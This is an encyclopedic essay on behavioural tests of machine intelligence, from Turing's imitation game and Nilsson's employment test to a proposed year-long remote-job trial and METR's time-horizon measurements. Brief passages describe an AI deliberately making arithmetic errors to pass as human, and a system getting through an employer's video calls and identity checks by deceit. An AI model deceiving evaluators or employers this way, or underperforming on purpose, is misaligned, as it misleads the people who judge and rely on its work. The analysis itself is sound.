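# Operational tests of machine intelligence: holding a remote job for a year and other behavioural criteria

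## What an operational test of intelligence is

An operational test of machine intelligence is a procedure for deciding, from an observable outcome, whether a machine is intelligent. The outcome that counts as passing is the test's criterion. The best-known example is the imitation game, or Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A machine does well in this test if people who question it by typed message often take it for a human. Other researchers have since proposed quite different criteria. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists criteria such as a robot going into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, or enrolling at a university and getting a degree.

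Paid work can also supply a criterion. In the remote-year test, an AI system takes an ordinary remote job, the kind a person does from home on a computer, and passes if it still has the job after a year. Steve Newman came close to this test in his 2023 essay *Beyond the Turing Test*, where he suggested that the key question about AI is no longer whether it can think but whether it can "hold down a job". The test can be run without a theory of intelligence, given an employer, a job description, and agreement in advance about what would count as losing the job.

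### What the employer would be hiring

"AI" is a loose term that covers several more precise ones. An AI model is a trained program that performs tasks such as prediction or text generation. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which combine one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and carry out tasks of many uncertain steps with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, act on the web or delegate to other agents as it works.

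A model becomes an agent mostly through its scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools. A language model without a scaffold could not keep a remote job, because it has no way to open its email. The candidate in a remote-year test is therefore always a model plus a scaffold, and both deserve credit for a pass. If engineers spent months fitting the scaffold to one company's invoices, they also deserve some of the credit.

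AI systems also differ in breadth. A narrow system does well in one limited area, such as chess, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) prefers to define it as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. This is much stricter if it means any task that some human can do, since no single person can do them all. MIRI describes general intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which roughly means achieving goals in many different areas with limited resources. People also often associate general intelligence with the ability to apply what one has learned in one area to others.

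Descartes drew this contrast long before computers existed. In a passage of the *Discourse on the Method* quoted in an archived 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he granted that machines might do some things as well as people or better. But he thought they would inevitably fail at others, because a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is "a universal instrument".

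### Why anyone wants a behavioural test

Attempts to test machines for intelligence by first defining it have not gone well. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wrote that the concept "remains rather murky" even for humans, and is murkier for machines, which may have different senses and bodies and live in different environments. Companies can also benefit from the vagueness. Ng complains that AGI has become a term of hype because companies announce that it is a few quarters away and justify this with a much lower bar than the public has in mind. This is harder to do when the criterion is made public beforehand.

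Looking inside the machine doesn't help much either. Turing wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental". Much the same is true of present AI models. Developers train them by adjusting enormous quantities of internal numbers until the outputs improve, and researchers can interpret only part of the result. But anyone can observe behaviour. In *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, Vincent Müller and Aladdin Ayesh (2012) argue that the Turing test is appealing because it makes "an abstract inner process" observable, so that people can evaluate machines on the same level as humans. They also reported that the field had no agreement on what a general test should look like.

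People already judge each other by behaviour. They decide that a colleague understands the budget from what she says and does. Turing pointed out that rejecting such evidence, taken to its extreme, means one can be sure a thing thinks only by being that thing. In ordinary life, he noted, people skip this argument and adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

### The imitation game

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a closely related question in "relatively unambiguous words". He considered it absurd to settle the original question by looking at how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", because the answer would then come from something like a Gallup poll.

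The replacement question is based on a game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them to work out which is the man and which is the woman. Their answers are typed so that the interrogator can't recognise them by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but writing that she is the woman does little good because the man can write the same. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

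Read literally, this could mean that the machine has to pass for a woman, and some scholars read it that way. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds that the textual evidence strongly favours the simpler, better-known version, in which an interrogator tries to tell one human from one machine. The interrogator knows that one of the two is a machine, so a program that fools someone who was not on guard has not passed the test.

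The typed format hides voices and also helps draw what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, so that a machine is not penalised for physical shortcomings such as its appearance. Within that limit, the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry), sets a small chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he remarks that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately introduce arithmetical mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

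He also compared the game, without the second player, to the viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This comparison is perhaps the best clue to what he thought the questioning was for. The examiner can ask follow-up questions, and a student who has only memorised an answer tends to run out of things to say after two or three.

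Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The 70 per cent and the five minutes, often treated as the pass mark, come from a forecast by Turing. He fixed neither a duration nor a number of games, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) notes in *The Turing Test*. Scholars still disagree about the scoring. Some use the figures in the forecast, some require the machine to beat chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some compare the interrogator's errors with those in the original game between a man and a woman. Turing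 was more cautious about the unrestricted game, saying in 1952 that success would take at least a hundred years.

The remote-year test is underspecified in a different way. It specifies how long the machine must hold a job, but not which job, to what standard, or with how much help from colleagues.

### Definition, sufficient sign, evidence

People can agree on a test of intelligence but disagree about what passing it would prove. They may disagree about whether passing is a sufficient condition for intelligence, which means that anything that passes must be intelligent, or a necessary condition, which means that anything intelligent must pass.

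Someone who offers a test as a definition of intelligence claims that passing it is both necessary and sufficient for being intelligent. Legg and Hutter quote Bringsjord and Schimanski, who count an agent as intelligent "if and only if" it does very well on every accepted and validated test of human intelligence. Under such a definition, the test results settle whether an agent is intelligent. A person who defined general intelligence as the ability to keep a remote job for a year would have to accept that any system that had done so was generally intelligent. That person would also have to deny general intelligence to a fine composer who could not keep such a job. Few people would accept either consequence, which suggests that they do not treat the criterion as a definition, even if they call it one.

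By Proudfoot's account, Turing treated doing well in the imitation game as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, "and therefore not a definition". He said in a 1952 radio discussion that he did not want to define thinking. Legg and Hutter object that a test used this way reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is.

The claim that passing a test is sufficient for intelligence has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nothing unintelligent could pass, even in principle. A standard objection to it is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a gigantic table. The weak version is that nothing unintelligent will pass in the world as we know it. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes philosophers as pulled both ways. The conventional view is that the Turing test is hopelessly flawed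 as a sufficient condition, yet if a machine passed a full-scale version, refusing to call it intelligent would look like "nothing but our orneriness".

In the third use, a pass is evidence that raises one's confidence by some amount and that later findings can outweigh. This is the least ambitious use and, for a job trial, the easiest to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing this way because his forecast was about probabilities. On this reading, a pass is very weak evidence if it comes from one short game against novices, but strong evidence if it comes from many long games with skilled interrogators.

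### False passes and false fails

A false pass happens when a system meets the criterion but lacks the quality the test is for. A false fail happens when a system has the quality but does not meet the criterion. A criterion that allows false passes is not sufficient for the quality, and one that allows false fails is not necessary for it.

The crudest way to pass a test falsely is fraud. The philosopher James Moor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a machine that passes the Turing test and is then found to have been operated remotely by a human. A remote job offers many opportunities for the same fraud. Other false passes involve no deceit. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories and aphorisms by a simple program named Racter. Racter would have met any criterion for machine authorship that required only a published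 book. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Newman calls this a "degenerate solution", since the book attracted interest only because a program had written it. An employer might similarly keep an AI system on staff for a year largely because it is an AI.

Turing worried more than his critics sometimes allow that an intelligent machine could fail his test. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would fail if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. In a remote-year test, a system could lose its job for the same refusal if its employer wanted customers to think they were writing to a person. It could also lose its job because the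 employer went bankrupt in the seventh month, for reasons unrelated to the system.

A pass is stronger evidence of intelligence when fewer unintelligent systems can pass. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, and that 80% of intelligent systems would last the year, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 100 such systems, 16 would be intelligent and last, and 8 would last without being intelligent, so a pass should raise her estimate from 20% to about 67%. If 40% of the unintelligent systems could last the year, 32 of them would, and a pass should raise her estimate to only about 33%. To estimate that rate, she needs to know how unintelligent systems do in the same job, which she can't learn just by watching the successful system more closely.

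Making the criterion stricter usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A test that required a year in each of five unrelated professions would pass fewer narrow systems, but most people would fail it too.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They say a good test has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as the degree to which a test measures what it is intended to measure. A test can be precise, repeatable and fair and still lack construct validity. The usual complaint against the imitation game is that it has this flaw. If typing errors and slow arithmetic help a machine to pass, the game partly measures how human the machine seems.

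The same gap exists with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions and answers that developers usually use to measure their models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems is reported as an ability to reason mathematically. Newman's example in *Toward Better AI Milestones* is the bar exam, a proxy for practising law that is much easier to mark than a legal career but leaves out a large part of the work. He recommends real tasks with real economic stakes partly to avoid this gap, and avoiding it is the main attraction of using a job as a test.

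A real job still tests only a sample of a worker's abilities. *Measuring what Matters* distinguishes several kinds of validity, and the remote-year test does better on some than on others. It has high face validity, meaning that it looks like a reasonable test of general ability. Another check is whether the results correlate with those of other tests for the same quality and not with measures of something else. The remote-year test could fail this check, because a year's employment might simply reflect how cheap the system is. Content validity, the degree to which the task covers all the important aspects of the quality, depends almost entirely on the job. A year of processing insurance claims requires reliability and the ability to work with bad databases, but may never require the worker to learn an unfamiliar subject from scratch.

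## Employment as the test, from Nilsson to a year of remote work

One way to avoid relying on the choice of a single job is to use every job. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed roughly this in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Until then, researchers could measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

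### Nilsson's employment test

A post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs. The sample comes from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, and Nilsson (2008) showed students the same sample in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. It includes office jobs, such as computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. By a rough count, a person could do about eight of the 22 mostly from home, so a test that uses only remote work leaves out more than half of the sample.

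Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He asked in reply what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans do them all only collectively, however. MIRI, which leaned towards the employment test as a working definition of AGI, ran into this problem when it sketched a more exact version. Someone would draw up a standard list of economically important jobs and give the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. MIRI admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no one person could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should learn much faster.

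Exams also reintroduce a problem that real work avoids. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that tests designed for humans rely on every test-taker having the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a poster of a child, because every human candidate can.

Later in the article, as MIRI recounts, Nilsson said it was enough to test whether people can automate the jobs, whether or not machines actually take them. This was partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. A job that disappears because nobody wants the product is no evidence about machines either way. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, Newman likes displacement as a yardstick but gives more reasons not to rely on counting displaced workers. Data on who does which task are often missing, employers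 adapt slowly, and the law may require a licensed human. The count would also show that a machine was good enough only long after it became so.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, used similar wording, asking some respondents to estimate when "machines could be built" to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The disadvantage of asking about capability is that employment statistics can't settle the question, so somebody has to run a trial.

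The employment test also does not specify how the machines acquire their abilities, so in principle 1,500 unrelated programs, one for each job, could score 100%. Nilsson argued that AI researchers should instead build "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities and can learn any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. This advice was not part of the criterion, though it is also a partial reply to anyone who thinks a patchwork of narrow skills could pass.

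*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes Nilsson's approach as pragmatic like Turing's, but focused on whether a machine could do useful things rather than whether it could pass for a person. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that his test counts conspicuous, paid jobs and ignores unpaid and unnoticed work. Every job includes some unnoticed work. A receptionist may be the only person in the building who knows which of two feuding managers to ask first. Someone who assesses her job from a list of tasks will miss this, and her employer might not think to list it either. But the employer would probably notice if that knowledge were missing, which is a reason to prefer a trial in a real job.

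### The coffee test and the robot college student

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a roadmap towards AGI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) argued that the variety of human intelligence made a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible, and they adopted Nilsson's educable system as a pragmatic goal instead. They objected that existing AI could not change jobs. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming. They compared this to giving a person brain surgery for each new sort of task. The first requirement they listed for AGI was therefore that it handle new tasks without reprogramming.

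The group described seven scenarios as milestones, including learning unfamiliar video games and attending a virtual school. The closest to paid work is the coffee test, based on a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure in which the robot starts at the front door of a typical home. The occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the occupant's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The occupant is in effect the judge, and the robot passes if it serves the right coffee.

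They thought a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. A developer could give the robot a database of every coffee machine ever manufactured, but could not prepare the exact movements for every kitchen. So they expected that the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. They regarded the test as a special case of Nilsson's, and making coffee would be a small part of the work of the housekeeping cleaner on his list.

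Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the roadmap, suggested the robot college student test in 2012. The machine enrols at a human university, takes classes as other students do, and passes if it gets its degree, so the university's ordinary examiners judge it. MIRI listed the coffee test, the college test and the employment test in order of apparent difficulty. That order looks less certain now. GPT-4, a 2023 language model, has no body with which to make coffee, but Newman notes that it outscored about 90% of the people who take the US bar exam.

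### Economically valuable work and drop-in workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes an earlier work-based definition from 1997, under which AGI must be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

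OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans at most valuable work, but it doesn't specify how to test this or who should judge, so people can disagree about whether it has already been met. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball said that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, was one of many who disagreed, and she called for clearer milestones.

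Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* also objects that valuable work keeps changing. People will invent new jobs that they do with AI, and AI will then have to learn those jobs before it counts as AGI. Old jobs drop off the list too, as with Nilsson's buggy whips. Freezing the list on a stated date would solve both problems. Every prefers to say that AGI has arrived once it makes economic sense to keep an agent running continuously. This is easy to observe, but a fairly unintelligent agent that monitors a mailbox might also be worth keeping on. A professor in the fictional dialogue *Barnettian AGI* uses a simpler test, whether the AI can replace more than half of all jobs.

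Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) popularised the idea of the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a company can hire like a remote employee without redesigning the work around it. He expected chatbots to develop into something like this as they became able to absorb a company's documents, think for longer and make full use of a computer. Because this was a forecast, he did not need to specify who would judge the system or what would count as a pass.

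People who want to bet on the forecast do need precise terms. The Manifold prediction market question *In what year will we have AGI* uses the drop-in remote worker as its criterion, and its description begins with a warning not to trade until the terms are clearer. Its creator decided that an AI doesn't count if it is both slower and more expensive than a person, and that using it must commonly make more sense than hiring someone. One suggestion in the discussion was to ask whether bosses filling remote positions generally prefer AI, ignoring reasons unrelated to job performance, such as law or public relations. That suggestion doesn't specify which workers to compare AI with, and AI might replace the cheapest and least skilled remote workers long before it replaces the median college graduate.

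### A million dollars, and a job kept secret

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted to test what AI can achieve in the world. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents. The test needs no examiner, because customers decide whether to buy and the bank balance shows the result.

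Suleyman said the aim was not to find out whether the machine is intelligent "as such". He called the systems that would pass "artificial capable intelligence" and placed them somewhere between the AI of 2023 and AGI. His instruction leaves it unclear whether the million is revenue or profit, which makes a big difference. A single result also depends heavily on luck. If a thousand copies of a mediocre system each backed a different gadget, a few might make the million, while most competent human shopkeepers would fail.

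The Turing-AGI Test, which Ng proposed in January 2026, is the closest of these to a remote job. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, and the subject does not know in advance what the work will be. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

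Ng's judge can choose work that would expose a lack of generality, whereas an employer who needs invoices processed has no reason to find out whether the worker could also plan a conference. But the judge has to invent the work, and a few days of invented work may be tidier than a real job.

### What the remote-year test has to specify

The remote-year test has no clear author, but the idea of a full year on the job goes back at least to 1996. That year Nilsson challenged robot builders to produce a robot that could run errands in a typical office building and do any task that people there might reasonably expect, given its sensors and moving parts. Nilsson (2010) repeats the challenge in his history of AI. The robot had to stay "on-the-job and functioning for a year" without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not think its builders could anticipate every task, so the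 robot would need to plan and learn. The remote-year test is much the same challenge, except that the machine works online instead of moving around an office.

In this test, an AI system takes an existing remote job on the terms offered to a human recruit and does the work for twelve months. It passes if the employer, who could have dismissed it at any time, still wants to keep it because its work is good. Several details must be specified before the test can give a result.

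A developer who can choose the job for the test will choose one that suits the system. It is better for someone else to choose it after the developer has handed over the system, from jobs that employers were already advertising to people. The job also determines the human standard. Newman argues that the right comparison is with the people who currently do the work, who are usually better at it than the average person through talent or years of practice.

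If the employer doesn't know the worker is an AI system, the system has to get through video calls and identity checks by deceit, and the trial becomes a very long imitation game. If everyone knows, colleagues may treat the system differently. When OpenAI staff connected ChatGPT to their workplace chat, people really disliked getting requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily have done the same work for the coworker, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman (quoted in Willison, 2026). A system that colleagues avoid could fail for that reason alone. One compromise is to tell the employer and the team, but have the work graded by people who don't know who did it.

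**What help is allowed.** *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) has a usable rule for individual tasks. A human may review the AI's output, as a supervisor would, but the AI has not done the task independently if the human has to redo or substantially revise it. Instructions are also a form of help. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, illustrates this with a clerical job in which some rules conflict. With the least help, the system is told only to process the documents in its inbox according to the job manual. With more help, it is also told which two rules to watch, and with the most help, it is told what to do when they conflict. New employees usually have only the manual and what they can find out by asking.

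The test should also limit the developer's help, and Nilsson's ban on returning to the factory is a good precedent. The employer may train the system as it would train a person, and the system may keep notes. But if the developer replaces the model with a better one halfway through the year, the two models count as different workers, each with about six months in the job.

To pass, Ng requires the AI to match a skilled human, and OpenAI's definition requires it to outperform humans. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* sets a lower standard, which is that a supervisor, client or regulator would consider the work satisfactory, though not necessarily perfect. This is probably closest to the standard people must meet to keep their jobs. The proposer should also say how the test treats a job that ends early. Dismissal for bad work is a failure, but the trial should be void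 if the company closes. The system should also cost about as much as a human worker, so that it can't pass just by being cheaper.

Success in one job is mainly evidence about that job. Unlike a person, a system can be copied, so a developer can run it in twenty jobs during the same year. The result could then be a fraction, as Nilsson wanted, showing the share of jobs it did successfully rather than a single pass or fail.

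In one possible strict version of the test, the developer hands over a finished system, and an independent body picks twenty advertised remote jobs in unrelated fields. Copies of the system start work with the usual induction and no special preparation. Their employers pay normal wages and may dismiss them at any time. Outside reviewers grade samples of their work alongside samples from human colleagues. The developer may repair a crashed server but may not change the model or write new tools for a particular job. After a year, the independent body publishes how many jobs the copies kept and why they lost the others.

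### The case for using a job

Hawkins points out that AGI researchers want systems that can do arbitrary human jobs but evaluate them on narrow individual tasks. The obvious remedy is to evaluate them on jobs. The case for this depends on several claims about what jobs are like.

One reason to use employment as a test is that jobs are varied. Someone in customer support has to understand a complaint, search a database, decide whether a refund is fair, write a tactful reply, and tell the engineers when the same fault keeps appearing. They may also have to deal with office politics. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky listed office politics in 1970 among the things machines would soon do, along with reading Shakespeare and greasing a car, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

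Jobs are also unscripted. Newman gives the example of being asked how to update the product plan in light of a competitor's announcement the day before. Nobody could have prepared an answer, and a good one requires a lot of knowledge about the company. He thinks ordinary job interviews are hopeless for testing AI because they contain few questions of this kind. Interviewers also tend to infer a person's wider competence from one good performance, and Newman quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that this inference fails for AI programs, whose competence may be extraordinarily narrow. Newman suggests trial projects instead, but he could not see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that involve a lot of contact with coworkers or customers. A real job includes that contact, and a year leaves time for many more surprises than a project does.

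Another argument for the test is that employers have a reason to judge carefully, because bad work costs them money. The judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, had less at stake, and Ng observes that simulated typing errors helped to fool them. Newman values the job market as a measure because clever demos can't easily distort it. However, employers judge whether a worker is worth the money, which is not quite the same as judging intelligence. Newman accepts that cheap AI could displace some workers before it matches their ability, but he expects "quick, cheap, crappy work" to win in relatively few jobs.

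Finally, it is hard to train a system on the answers to an employment test. Ng says that when a test set is public, AI teams end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. Hawkins recommends out-of-time testing, a precaution from data science in which developers train a system only on material from before a certain date and then test it on problems that people solved later. For example, they could test whether a system trained only on material from before the Bitcoin paper could produce something equivalent to it. A job provides the same safeguard, since most of the coming year's work doesn't exist when the developer finishes the system. The safeguard is weaker for repetitive jobs, because if next year's support tickets resemble last year's, a system trained on the old ones has already been trained on much of the work. A conscientious new employee would also read the old tickets,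 though.

If all these claims are true of a particular job, general ability is a good explanation for a pass, because preparing separately for everything that might come up would take too much work. Adams and colleagues gave the same reason for the coffee test. But the claims have to be true together. Employers have used payroll software for decades, they would lose money if it made mistakes, and it had no published set of questions to train on. Nobody concludes that it is intelligent, because its work is repetitive and scripted.

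## What a year of work tests that a short task does not

Payroll software runs for years, so lasting a year is not hard in itself. A year in a job is a harder test than a day only if later work depends on what the worker learned, promised or got wrong months earlier. Most research has looked at the related question of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it.

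### Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree. He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A 1-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects and at saying what happens when someone pushes a string. A 1-minute AGI would also beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams and doing most white-collar tasks, such as giving a legal opinion. Ngo's one-day examples include negotiating a business deal and developing an app, and his one-month examples include founding a startup, supervising a large project and becoming proficient in a new field.

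A 1-year AGI would need to beat the experts at "basically everything". Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people longer than a year, but Ngo thinks people can almost always break these into parts that don't require the full context. In 2023 he judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming 1-hour AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be harder partly because the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more real time, so developers get less data.

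Ngo's 1-year AGI has to beat most experts at most tasks, which is harder than doing one job acceptably. But his standard is easier than the remote-year test in another way, because it limits only the human's time. A 1-year AGI might finish a year's project in an afternoon and never have to deal with a client who changes her mind months into the project.

The time t also excludes the expert's years of training. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, pointed out in a comment on Ngo's post that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions that took him years to build. Byrnes suggested comparing the machine with a person who starts the task knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

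### How METR measures time horizons

Ngo offered a definition but no test procedure. METR uses mainly software tasks to measure an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation uses over a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They had up to eight hours and earned extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

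P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, reports that its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

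The long end of the scale is uncertain because it has few tasks and few measured human times. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for all but 5 of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of growth barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 about 38 hours on a different set of tasks, using human times that a language model estimated.

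Forecasters have still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a program can check but were weaker on those that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

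Extending the trend to a year assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. A working year of 250 eight-hour days is 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long as 12 hours, or 7.4 doublings. METR originally found a doubling about every seven months, while Newsroom America gives four. At those rates, counting from February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working year between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Going from a day to a year could be harder still, or easier.

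Even a horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks would not mean a system could keep a job for a year. METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know much less about a project than the people who work on it every day. Its tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

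Data from real work suggest that this matters a lot. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are shaky because the METR horizons were extrapolated through another index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

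### What only duration brings in

Byrnes once helped design an unusual new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had a large set of concepts that applied only to that device. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad consequences, even if nobody had raised the idea. A short task can test whether a worker has this kind of knowledge, but not whether the worker can acquire it.

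Present AI agents mostly learn on the job by keeping notes, since the model itself usually stays the same while it works. Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. He argues that no amount of text in front of GPT-2 would turn it into GPT-3, its far more capable successor. He predicted that a month of original lidar research would be "forever beyond" large language models without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo replied that such research is a one-month task, so under his framework it already requires a 1-month AGI. The question is still open, though systems have come closer. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Byrnes was talking about work that takes months, with much of that time spent defining the problem.

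A long-serving worker also remembers people and past decisions. By the eighth month she knows that the finance director wants the figures before the explanation, and that the team rejected a cheap supplier in spring because its deliveries were late. Because she remembers the reason, she can suggest trying the supplier again once it has a new warehouse. METR's tasks are self-contained by design, and benchmarks of freelance and office work generally start afresh with each task, so neither tests much of this kind of memory.

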